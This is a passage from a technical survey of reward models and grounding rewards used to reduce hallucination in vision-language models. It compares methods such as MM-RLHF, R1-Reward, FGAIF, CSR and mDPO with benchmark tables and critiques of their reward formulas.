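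The dataset was built from ten million questions by grouping the images by similarity and sampling about 30,000 questions across the groups. These cover descriptions, short questions, multiple choice, video and safety. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers to each question and wrote down their reasons. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

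The annotators also dealt with ties, which most datasets exclude. If all the answers were equally bad, an annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the chosen answer. If all were equally good, the annotator added deliberate errors to one to create a rejected answer. Any two answers with different ranks form a pair, which gives more than 120,000 pairs.

#### A critique before the score

Zhang and colleagues used the annotators' reasons to train a reward model from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The model writes a critique of the answer, then computes a score from the question, answer and critique. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for predicting the text of the critique and one for ranking the pair correctly (the Bradley-Terry loss again). The annotators' notes were accurate but too short to be useful as training text, so the team instructed GPT-4o to expand them without adding new judgements.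 During training, the scoring part received these expanded critiques as input instead of the model's own.

They tested the idea on 170 pairs that they had held back:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75% | 50% |
| Critique learned from the original notes, then score | 79% | 57% |
| Critique learned from the expanded notes, then score | 85% | 67% |
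| Score from human critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The last row is close to the upper limit for accuracy, since a human critique usually reveals the verdict. It suggests that the scoring part uses critiques well and that most remaining mistakes come from the model's own critiques. On questions about images, those critiques mostly fail by missing an error in the answer. The test set is small, and accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on long answers but fell from 79% to 71% on short ones.

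#### Weighting pairs by reward margin

The policy training is again DPO, and the reward model's role is to decide how much each pair counts. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a pair ranked first and fourth teaches more reliably than one ranked third and fourth. They took the margin δ, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and used it to set β in the DPO loss:

β(δ) = β₀ · (1 + w · (1 − e^(−kδ)))

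The default β₀ was 0.1. The parameter w sets the maximum increase, and k sets how quickly β rises with the margin. With w at 1 and k at 0.5 (values chosen here for illustration), a margin of 0.2 gives a β of 0.11 and a margin of 4 gives 0.19. β cannot fall below the default, so if the reward model disagrees with the annotators, the pair still counts as it would in ordinary DPO.

Unlike a weight, β has an effect that changes during training. At the start, doubling β for a pair doubles that pair's gradient. Later, the gradient can be smaller than it would have been with the lower β, because the loss levels off sooner. The method therefore makes the policy learn clear-cut pairs faster, but not necessarily more thoroughly.

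#### Gains in conversation and safety, little change in hallucination

Zhang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on 27 benchmarks. These are some of the results for the largest, LLaVA-OneVision-7B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on WildVision (conversation) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 62.3 | 69.3 |
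| MMBench (general ability) | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| POPE, hardest questions | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Captions with an invented object (lower is better) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, average score (0 to 6) | 3.22 | 4.08 |

The model became much more pleasant to talk to and much safer, but its hallucination measures barely moved, except for its average score on MMHal-Bench, which rose steeply. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements in hallucination notable. But just as many answers contained a hallucination as before, so the higher score must come from more informative answers, as it did for LLaVA-RLHF. With hallucinations in 37 of the 96 answers, the highest possible average is 4.46, and the trained model scored not far below that.

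The smaller models show much the same pattern. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 49.0% to 46.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and rose from 55.2% to 55.4% for InternVL2-1B.

There are several possible reasons why the 120,000 careful comparisons in MM-RLHF reduced hallucination less than 1,400 corrections did for Muffin. Muffin was a weaker model with more errors to remove. The answers in MM-RLHF came from models much stronger than the ones being trained, so the rejected answers may not contain the mistakes that a 7B model makes. Faithfulness was only one of three criteria behind each ranking. The data include separate faithfulness scores, but Zhang and colleagues left using them in training to future work. They also kept the vision encoder frozen, so training could not improve what the model extracts from an image. None of their main experiments separates these explanations.

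### Kinds of reward model

Developers who want to use reinforcement learning still need a model that scores new answers. The simplest design is the usual one, which adds a layer, called a scalar head, that outputs one number. Zang and colleagues built InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward this way, replacing the last layer of an existing 7B vision-language model with a score head. They computed the score from the model's internal features, averaged over all tokens. They trained the language model and the head but left the vision encoder unchanged. For the new part of their preference data, they used GPT-4o or an automatic check against the known solution to find answers worse than a reference answer. To stop the model from treating length as quality, they removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one.

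*BaseReward* (2025) uses the same basic design and relies on scale. Its reward model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a two-layer scoring head, trained on 2.8 million preference pairs using only the standard pairwise loss. A second model, built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B and trained on the same data, provides an extra vote.

A scalar head is quick to run, but nobody can tell from a score of 1.7 whether the model noticed the missing ferry. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare two answers in writing and then choose one. They first had GPT-4o write example reasoning for 200,000 pairs, then applied reinforcement learning to the harder pairs, those on which GPT-4o had needed more than one attempt or had failed.

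The reward for this training was itself a composite. At first the model sometimes argued that answer 2 was better and then chose answer 1, because the reward depended on the choice alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another model check whether the reasoning and the choice agreed, and used

reward = correct · (1 + 0.5 · consistent) + 0.5 · format

where each term is 1 or 0. If they had simply added the consistency bonus, a wrong choice with matching reasoning and the right format would have earned 1 point out of a possible 2. With the product it earns 0.5, and consistency pays only when the choice is right. The same trick could protect a composite reward for image descriptions, where a bonus for style, say, could apply only to answers that pass the grounding check.

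Wang and colleagues addressed a different problem, the scarcity of preference data about images compared with text. They trained their reward model, RoVRM, in three phases. The first used text-only comparisons to teach general preferences. The second used preferences about images, but with a written caption in place of each picture. The third used the pictures themselves. Before each of the first two phases, they selected only the examples whose effect on the reward model's weights most resembled that of the data in the phase that followed, which left 20,000 text comparisons and 10,000 caption comparisons.

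With the text phase, 5,000 image comparisons worked about as well as 83,000 did without it. Without any image comparisons, the reward model performed worse, particularly in reinforcement learning. This would be expected if text can teach a model to reward accuracy but not to detect whether an object, such as a ferry, is in an image.

### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

Two benchmarks are in common use. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 problems that cover general questions, hallucination and reasoning, and a reward model has to identify the better of two answers. Multimodal RewardBench, from Yasunaga and colleagues, covers more subjects but has no separate category for hallucination. The following scores all come from 2025 papers, and the commercial models are from 2024 and early 2025:

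| Judge | How it judges | VL-RewardBench, all | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 65.8% | 67.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 67.2% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 66.3% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | Critique, then score | 50.2% | 50.5% | 67.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | Scalar head | 65.8% | 62.5% | 66.6% |
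| R1-Reward | Reasoning, then choice | 71.9% | 85.7% | 82.2% |
| R1-Reward, majority of 15 attempts | Reasoning, then choice | 76.5% | 89.1% | 83.3% |

Newer commercial models have replaced those in the table, so the table is more useful for comparing designs than for judging today's best reward models. R1-Reward scored well above the others on hallucination. InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward scored below all three commercial models in that category, although its developers claim the best result on VL-RewardBench. They base that claim on its average across the three categories, which is 70.0% largely because it scored 84.7% on general questions, where R1-Reward scored 63.8%.

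MM-RLHF-Reward-7B scores each answer separately, so guessing would pick the better one about half the time. The model did no better than that on hallucination, although it had ranked 85% of pairs correctly on its own developers' test. The later R1-Reward paper attributes the higher score to training data that closely resembled the test. The same reward model's accuracy can vary widely depending on where the pairs come from.

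Overlap between training and test data might also have helped R1-Reward. Its training set included pairs from RLAIF-V and VLFeedback. Zhang and colleagues say that Multimodal RewardBench has minimal overlap with this data, but they don't say the same of VL-RewardBench, where the hallucination score comes from.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence about design by training different kinds of reward model from the same base on the same 200,000 pairs. The scalar version did poorly. The version that writes a critique before scoring beat it in most cases, and they think the critique explains its advantage on hallucination. The version that compares two answers directly worked better than either, even before any reinforcement learning. But PPO needs a separate score for each answer, so a developer has to convert this version's choices into scores, for example by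 counting how many other answers each one beats.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

None of these papers shows that a reward model with a higher benchmark score produces a policy that hallucinates less. The main experiments with R1-Reward test it only as a judge. Zang and colleagues used their reward model for PPO, and the resulting policy improved in conversation, from 37.5 to 74.6 on WildVision, with little change in general knowledge. But they report no hallucination benchmark for that policy, and they did not train a second one with a weaker reward model for comparison.

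In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers to each question, ranked the answers with various reward models and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Better reward models brought only marginal improvements. Training on human rankings of answers from other, mostly stronger models worked far better. This comparison changes both the judge and the source of the answers, so it doesn't show which matters more. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small model sometimes gives the same wrong answer all eight times, in which case even a perfect judge can't pick a better one.

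The most informative results are in *RoVRM*. Wang and colleagues used each version of their reward model in two ways with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first, the model wrote eight answers and the reward model picked the best, with no further training. In the second, they trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The table gives the hallucination rate on AMBER, which was 37.1% for the original model:

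| Data for the reward model | Best of eight answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Image comparisons only | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| With selected caption comparisons | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| With all text and caption comparisons | 25.1% | 32.2% |
| With selected text comparisons | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| With selected text and caption comparisons (RoVRM) | 23.9% | 23.4% |

RoVRM was best both at picking the best of eight answers and at training a policy, so a better reward model can produce a policy that hallucinates less. But two of the other versions picked better answers than the plain reward model and still trained worse policies. Wang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning needs a more accurate reward model, because the size of the difference between two scores matters as well as their order. A reward benchmark uses fixed pairs, so it is more like picking the best of eight and can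 miss reward model errors that appear during policy training.

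## Rewarding claims that match the image

Many grounding terms compare the claims in an answer with something known about the image or detected in it. Such a term produces a separate score that the developer can weight, inspect or leave out, unlike the captions in LLaVA-RLHF.

Methods differ mainly in what they compare the answer with. Those from 2024 used object detectors, other vision-language models and image-text similarity. More recent ones also use target boxes and lists of visual facts, often to train models that reason at length before they answer.

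### Checking nouns with an object detector

In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined an automatic check with human judgement. The automatic check extracts the nouns from a description and passes them to Grounding DINO, a detector that can search an image for any object named in words. A noun gets a positive score if the detector finds the object and a penalty if it does not. The images need no labels, so the check is easy to run on large collections.

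Yan and colleagues note that the detector can't assess attributes or layouts, and that it doesn't work for "stuff", the vision research term for regions without a countable shape, such as grass or sky. Its results also depend on a confidence threshold (0.25 in ViGoR). A lower threshold lets more invented objects pass, and a higher one penalizes true mentions of small or half-hidden objects.

To cover the rest, 15 annotators spent about three weeks assessing 15,440 descriptions of COCO images sentence by sentence. For each faulty sentence, they chose a type of error, such as an invented object, a wrong attribute, a wrong relationship or an unreasonable guess. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of LLaVA to predict these verdicts. The model receives the image and the description up to and including a given sentence, and predicts the verdict for that sentence only.

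To use the two signals, they had LLaVA write five descriptions for each of 25,574 images and calculated a penalty for each description:

penalty = a · (detector penalties, normalised) + b · (reward-model penalties, normalised)

The normalisation uses each signal's variance. They chose the description with the lowest penalty, using positive scores to break ties. They then deleted any sentence in it that named an object judged to be absent, and fine-tuned LLaVA on the remaining text. This is rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, although the same score could serve as a reward.

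The ablation compares each signal alone with the combination. GPT-4V ranked descriptions by four models for 300 images, with 1 as the best rank and 4 as the worst:

| Signal used to select descriptions | Hallucination | Attributes | Relations | Detail | Average of seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Human-trained reward model only | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.49 | 2.96 | 2.55 |
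| Both | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The four ranks add up to 10, so the original LLaVA's average rank is about 3.2. Each signal helped, and the combination was best. Surprisingly, the detector did better than a reward model that took three weeks of annotation, even on attributes and relations, which the detector can't check. Deleting whole sentences may remove wrong attributes along with invented objects. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4V's overall impression influenced its ranking on every criterion, since the ranks hardly vary between columns.

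The human-trained version also depended partly on the detector, because the reward model started from a LLaVA that Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned with the detector's help.

On POPE, the average F1 rose from 67.8 to 83.8. A model that answers "yes" to every question would score 66.7, so the original LLaVA barely distinguished present objects from absent ones, and much of the gain must come from learning to answer "no". On MMHal-Bench, the score rose from 1.3 to 1.6.

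Yan and colleagues also tested whether judging each sentence separately helps. On MME, a broad benchmark of visual abilities, LLaVA scored 960 before training, 1,027 with a reward model that gave one verdict per description, and 1,309 with sentence-level verdicts. However, they report the same 1,309 elsewhere for the full system, which includes the detector. If the two results come from the same model, some of the apparent benefit of sentence-level verdicts comes from the detector.

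### Separate penalties for objects, attributes and relations

A vision-language model can check claims that a detector cannot. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) uses one to build a grounding term with three parts. ChatGPT breaks each segment of a description into "atomic facts", which are claims too small to divide further. From a sentence about a cat on a red velvet couch, it extracts two facts about objects (there is a couch, there is a cat), two about attributes (the couch is red, the couch is velvet) and one about a relation (the cat is lying on the couch). LLaVA-1.5 then judges whether each fact is consistent with the image.

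Each segment gets three labels, one per type of fact. A label is 1 if any fact of that type is wrong and 0 if all are right, with a separate label for segments that contain no such fact. Jing and Du trained three reward models to predict these labels, using descriptions of 3,500 images, and then trained a 7B LLaVA with PPO on another 14,000. The reward for token t is

r_t = − Σ_types Σ_segments [t ends segment i] · w_type · r_type,i

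The bracket is 1 at the last token of a segment and 0 elsewhere, and r_type,i is the corresponding reward model's output for that segment. If a description starts accurately but then mentions a boat that isn't in the image, the penalty comes at the end of the segment with the boat rather than at the end of the whole answer, which makes it easier for PPO to link the penalty to the error. The paper does not report the weights w.

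Like RLAIF-V, the method relies on single claims being easy to judge. Jing and Du cite earlier work in support, but they don't measure how often LLaVA-1.5's labels are wrong. If r stands for a predicted error, as the minus sign in the formula suggests, a correct segment gets no reward, so a model can also avoid penalties by writing less.

They removed each reward model in turn, and also tried a single conventional reward model for whole answers, trained on AI feedback:

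| Version | CHAIR, captions with an invented object | POPE (F1) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 81.0 | 1.76 | 67% |
| One reward model for whole answers | 7.0% | 81.4 | 2.41 | 60% |
| Without the object model | 6.8% | 81.5 | 2.31 | 56% |
| Without the attribute model | 6.3% | 82.4 | 2.56 | 45% |
| Without the relation model | 6.4% | 82.6 | 2.64 | 44% |
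| All three | 6.2% | 83.4 | 3.09 | 36% |

All three reward models helped, the object model most. Removing either the attribute or the relation model hardly affected CHAIR, as expected, since it counts only objects, but on MMHal-Bench it led to hallucinations in about eight or nine more answers out of 96. The single reward model did much worse than the three together, but it neither separated the types of error nor located them within the answer, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

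The hallucination rate fell from 67% to 36%, whereas the reward used by Sun and colleagues left it unchanged. The starting point appears to be the same, since the MMHal-Bench figures without reinforcement learning match those of LLaVA-SFT+. Oddly, CHAIR fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight captions out of 1,000, even though every training prompt asked for a detailed description of an image and CHAIR is the measure in the table that uses descriptions. The largest gain was on questions of a kind that the training did not include. A second training run would help to show how much of the gain on the 96 questions is due to chance.

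### Image-text similarity

A similarity score compares the whole text with the whole image, so it doesn't need the list of nouns or claims that detectors and judging models check. The usual tool is CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the text matches the image.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, added this score to a method in which a model produces its own preference data. Their method, known as CSR, scores each sentence s with

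R(s) = 0.9 · R_I(s) + 0.1 · R_T(s)

R_I is 100 times the CLIP cosine between the sentence and the image, or zero if the cosine is negative. R_T is the probability the policy assigns to the sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. The policy writes several candidates for each sentence and continues from those with the highest and lowest scores. A complete answer's score is the sum of its sentences' scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers then form a pair for DPO. Zhou and colleagues ran this process three times on the same set of about 13,000 prompts, with each later round starting from the model produced by the previous one.

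Three rounds improved LLaVA-1.5 by an average of 7.62% at 7B and 5.25% at 13B across all benchmarks, with smaller gains in each round. Over half of the gain at 7B came from CHAIR, which supplies two of the twelve scores in the average. The next table gives the share of captions with an invented object and the score on a 60-question version of LLaVA-Bench. In the middle row, the model rates its own answers without CLIP.

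| Training | 7B, captions with an invented object | 7B, LLaVA-Bench | 13B, captions with an invented object | 13B, LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% | 63.4 | 48.3% | 70.7 |
| Self-rewarding without CLIP | 24.0% | 61.2 | 37.0% | 65.6 |
| CSR | 21.0% | 71.1 | 28.0% | 74.7 |

Self-rewarding without CLIP reduced hallucination by 24.8 points in the 7B model, and adding the CLIP similarity score brought the reduction to 27.8. In the 13B model, the score increased the reduction from 11.3 to 20.3 points. Its benefit was clearer on LLaVA-Bench, where self-rewarding alone made both models worse.

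Zhou and colleagues also tested the two parts of the formula separately. The average benchmark score at 7B was 66.6 before training, 68.5 with only the model's own probability, 67.5 with only the similarity score and 72.4 with both. At 13B the corresponding figures were 68.1, 68.1, 69.2 and 72.0. At both sizes, using the two parts together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

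This result is hard to reconcile with the published formula. R_I can reach 100, while R_T is a probability and cannot exceed 1. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has an R_T of about 0.01. Even at its maximum, R_T adds only 0.1 to the score, the same as a change of about 0.001 in the cosine. The formula as written should therefore behave much like similarity alone. Perhaps the code rescales the two scores, or the versions in the ablation differed in some other way.

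Because an answer's total is a sum over its sentences and no sentence can have a negative score, adding a sentence can never lower the total, even if the sentence is false. Zhou and colleagues also chose the check's CLIP vision encoder to match the one in the policy. If that encoder fails to register a small object, both the policy and the check are likely to miss it.

### One caption, three checks

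Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog lying under a bench, and a model writes "A brown dog is lying on a bench." The caption makes four claims: there is a dog, there is a bench, the dog is brown, and it is lying on the bench. Only the last is false. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the scores for this caption and a corrected one.

| Check | What it compares with the image | "…lying on a bench" | "…lying under a bench" |
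|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | The nouns "dog" and "bench" | 2 of 2 found: 1.00 | 2 of 2 found: 1.00 |
| Image-text similarity | The whole sentence | 0.305 | 0.310 |
| Claim-checking judge | Each of the four claims | 3 of 4 supported: 0.75 | 4 of 4 supported: 1.00 |

The detector gives both captions the full score because it outputs the same two boxes, labelled "dog" and "bench", whichever preposition the caption uses. A program could also compare the positions of the boxes, which would help with "to the left of". This would help less with "under", because the bench's box includes the space between its legs, and the dog's box lies inside it either way. For relations such as "feeding" or "looking at", the boxes contain hardly any evidence. The detector would probably have caught a false claim that the image contained a bicycle.

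The correct sentence has the higher similarity score here, but only by 0.005. Both sentences contain nearly the same words, and a single vector for a whole sentence tends to reflect its topic more than how its parts relate. A synonym in the caption could easily reverse such a small difference. Training often depends only on which answer scored higher. CSR pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference can have as much influence as a large one.

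Only the judge tests the false claim itself. With FGAIF's three labels, the caption would get no penalty for objects or attributes and one for the relation. But the judge has to be right about every claim. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four verdicts right for only 66% of captions. It is also the most expensive of the three checks, since it needs one model to extract the claims and another to verify them. (Matching keywords would be cheaper, but such a check can backfire by rewarding the right words in a false sentence.)

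### Rewarding the right box

Some training questions come with a box around the relevant object. The model can then draw its own box around the evidence before it answers, and a reward can compare the two boxes. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A box just beside the target scores the same as one in the wrong corner of the image, so the model gets no guidance until its box overlaps the target. A distance reward avoids this by giving partial credit for boxes near the target.

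Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Reason*, use a distance reward to train a method called LoRe. The model first writes the coordinates of the most relevant region. The software then doubles the stored value vectors for the visual tokens in that region, which gives them more influence on the rest of the answer. The centre-proximity reward is

r_center = max(0, 1 − distance between box centres / (√2 · s))

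where s is the largest coordinate value. This is one of three parts of the box term:

r_loc = 0.10 · r_box + 0.05 · r_boxfmt + 0.15 · r_center

Here r_box is a bonus for giving a box at all, and r_boxfmt is a bonus for writing the coordinates in a readable form. The total reward also includes r_acc for the correct answer and r_fmt for the answer's format:

R = min{1, r_acc + (1 − r_acc) · (0.03 · r_fmt + r_loc)}

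When the answer is fully correct, the answer reward r_acc is 1 and the other terms have no effect, so a correct answer with a misplaced box gets the same reward as one with a perfect box. The box term affects the reward only when the answer is wrong or partly right. It matters most on questions the model always gets wrong, where the answer reward alone would give GRPO no differences between responses to learn from.

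The formula also rewards producing a box much more than putting it in exactly the right place. Suppose s is 1,000 and the target is a small sign. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.33 with a perfect box. If the box is 100 units away and misses the sign completely, r_center is still 0.93 and the total is 0.32. Without any box, the total would be 0.03.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. V* is a benchmark of small details in high-resolution images, and COCO-ObjQA is their own set of 8,537 multiple-choice questions about single objects.

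| Version | Average IoU on COCO-ObjQA | COCO-ObjQA accuracy | V* accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 86.9% | 72.4% |
| LoRe without training | 0.31 | 89.4% | 77.4% |
| LoRe with the full reward | 0.43 | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Full reward minus the box term | 0.28 | 89.2% | 78.2% |
| Full reward minus the answer term | 0.40 | 84.8% | 70.1% |

Removing the box term lowered both the overlap and the accuracy, so learning to place boxes helped the model answer. Because the ablation removes all three parts of the box term at once, it can't separate the effect of centre proximity from that of the bonus for giving a box.

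The last row shows the limits of a box reward. Without the answer term, the model still learned to place its boxes almost as well as with the full reward, but its answers were worse than the original model's. The same problem can arise with the dog under the bench. A model can draw an accurate box around the dog and the bench and still write that the dog is on the bench, because a box marks a location without describing what is there.

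Chen and colleagues measured this more directly by replacing the trained model's boxes with reference boxes. This corrected 20.7% of the model's errors on V*, 38.1% on COCO-ObjQA, and 16.3% on HR-Bench, a third benchmark. It also changed about 2% of all answers from right to wrong. The reference boxes for V* and HR-Bench came from an automatic tool and are only approximate, which may explain some of the remaining errors there. But the COCO-ObjQA boxes came from human annotations, and more than 60% of the errors on that benchmark remained.

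All three benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. They test whether a model can find a detail when asked about it, so a model could do well on them and still invent details in a long description.

### Rewarding visual facts in the reasoning

Models that reason step by step make many claims about the image before answering. Developers often train them with a reward for the correct final answer, plus a small one for format. These rewards can reinforce false claims. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a geometry problem in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B referred to a right triangle that is not in the figure and still reached the correct answer. Rewarding only the answer makes the whole chain of reasoning more likely, including the false claim about the triangle.

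Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with a reward for accuracy and format only. They then examined samples of the trained models' mistakes on two mathematics benchmarks and found that between 68% and 78% came from misreading the image.

The paper also concludes that this training does not significantly improve perception, but the evidence is weak. It compared each model's perception on 50 problems before and after training. For each model, the result differed on only six problems, split five to one for Qwen2-VL and four to two for Qwen2.5-VL. With six differences, the statistical test could have reached significance only if all six had gone the same way, so it would have missed anything but a large improvement.

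Their remedy is a reward for stating the right visual facts. A stronger model first solves each training problem, and a language model extracts the facts about the figure from its solution, such as "GE = 10". A manual check found that 96% of these facts were accurate. During training, a judging model reads the policy's answer and decides whether it contains each fact. With m reference facts, the perception reward is

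r_v = (number of reference facts that appear in the answer) / m

and the total is

r = α · r_format + β · r_accuracy + γ · r_v + r_repetition

where the last term penalizes repetition. The judge compares one text with another and never has to look at the image. This makes its task easier, and Xiao and colleagues chose the approach partly because they feared that a multimodal reward model would lead to reward hacking.

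ViGoR's detector penalties and FGAIF's error labels penalize false claims but not omissions. The perception reward does the reverse, although a false claim still lowers the score if it displaces a reference fact. For example, if the reference is the four true facts about the dog under the bench, an answer that states all four and adds a bicycle that is not there gets a perception reward of 4/4. A judge that checks each claim against the image would give it 4/5. A policy can therefore raise its score by mentioning everything that might be in the reference. This may do little harm in geometry problems, because an invented triangle often leads to a wrong answer. An open description has no final answer to check, so a developer would also need a penalty for false claims.

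Xiao and colleagues trained their model on only 1,442 problems and report better results than Vision-R1, which used 200,000 examples. The two models differ in data and training procedure as well as reward, so this comparison alone cannot show how much the perception reward contributed.

Vision-SR1, another method from 2025, does not need reference facts or an outside judge. The model writes a description meant to contain everything needed to answer the question. The same model then tries to answer from the description, without the image, and the description earns a reward if the answer is correct. This favours descriptions that are complete enough for the question. But the reward does not penalise false details that do not affect the answer, and on a question with four options, a useless description earns the reward a quarter of the time by luck. The model could also write its answer into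 the description, which would make the second attempt useless as a test.

PEARL, also from 2025, makes perception a condition for rewarding reasoning. Each training problem comes with a checklist of simple questions about the image with easily verified answers, and the model must do well on the checklist before its reasoning on the main problem can earn a reward. This prevents a lucky final answer from making up for a misread figure, as it could if the perception score were simply added to the rest of the reward. The drawback is that a model with weak perception may rarely meet the condition and so learn little about reasoning. Passing the checklist also shows only that the model can identify the relevant facts when asked about them, and it may still answer the main question from learned patterns instead of the image.

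## Rewarding answers that depend on the image

To check an answer against the image, a developer needs information about what the image contains, from captions, bounding boxes, a detector or a judging model. Another group of grounding terms avoids this requirement by measuring whether the answer would change if the model could not see the image or saw a different one.

### The same answer with and without the image

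Most of these terms build on one quantity:

gap = log π(answer | image, question) − log π(answer | question alone)

A positive gap means the image made the answer more likely, and a gap of zero means the image didn't change the answer's probability.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen without a refrigerator, and the question is "Is there a refrigerator?" Without the photograph, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, because most kitchens have one. The table uses made-up numbers to show three ways the model could respond to the photograph. The last column uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

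| What the model does with the image | Probability of "yes" | Likelier answer | Gap for that answer | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that there is no refrigerator | 0.10 | No (correct) | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| Ignores the image | 0.80 | Yes (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes a white cupboard for a refrigerator | 0.99 | Yes (wrong) | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The gap measures how much the answer depends on the image, not whether the answer is correct. It distinguishes the model that ignores the image from the one that reads it correctly, but the mistake about the cupboard also has a positive gap because the image influenced that answer. If the white object were a refrigerator, the answer would be correct, but the probabilities, and therefore the gap, could be the same.

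It also favours answers that are unlikely without the image. Since "yes" already has a probability of 0.8 without the image, its gap can't exceed 0.22, while the gap for "no" can reach 1.61. Training can also widen the gap without improving the answer. If the probability of "yes" without the image fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the gap for the cupboard mistake would more than triple, to 0.68, although the model would still report a refrigerator that isn't there.

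### Preference pairs that differ only in the image

In an ordinary DPO pair the image stays the same and the answers differ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, added pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and the images differ. The preferred image is the original, and the rejected one is a small random crop, less than 20% of it. The loss for such a pair is

loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(answer | image) / π_ref(answer | image)] − β log [π_θ(answer | crop) / π_ref(answer | crop)] )

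Rearranging the terms inside σ gives β times the difference between the policy's gap and the reference model's gap. The loss therefore falls as the answer comes to depend more on the full image than it did before training.

The idea came from a test in which Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 of the preference pairs behind Silkie, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. They concluded that a model trained with DPO can learn which answers sound better and neglect the image. Reward models can learn the same shortcut. The test is limited evidence, though, because DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on 96 questions, which left little improvement to lose when the images were removed.

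The results from the new pairs are stronger evidence. The full method, mDPO, also has an anchor, a loss term that discourages lowering the chosen answer's probability below its value under the reference model.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
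| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

For Bunny, leaving out the image pairs raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42% to 53%, nearly DPO's level, and leaving out the anchor raised it to 48%. About half of Bunny's gain over DPO in the MMHal-Bench score came from one of the eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image, where the average rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Bunny's answers also covered fewer of the objects that were present, so some of the improvement on AMBER may come from describing less of the image. LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above its original level.

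The choice of rejected image also affected how often Bunny invented objects. On another benchmark, 27.0% of its descriptions contained an invented object when the rejected image was a small crop of the original, compared with 40.7% when it was an unrelated photograph. Wang and colleagues think an unrelated photograph is too easy to tell from the original.

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves a similar photograph from the training set to use as a harder substitute. A strong model writes an answer about the original image, and GPT-4o mini removes the words for objects, attributes and relationships. The model then fills in the blanks while looking at the retrieved photograph. If the completed text differs enough from the original, it becomes the rejected answer and the retrieved photograph becomes the rejected image. Otherwise, the procedure tries the next most similar photograph.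 This check reduces the risk of choosing a photograph that the original answer describes equally well, which would make training discourage a true statement.

The gains were small. With 11,000 images, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on HallusionBench, a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading questions, from 46.3% to 47.6%. To test the image pairs, Xing and colleagues compared the full loss with ordinary DPO on the same data:

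| Model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | DPO plus image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, random objects | 88.14 | 88.18 | 88.65 |
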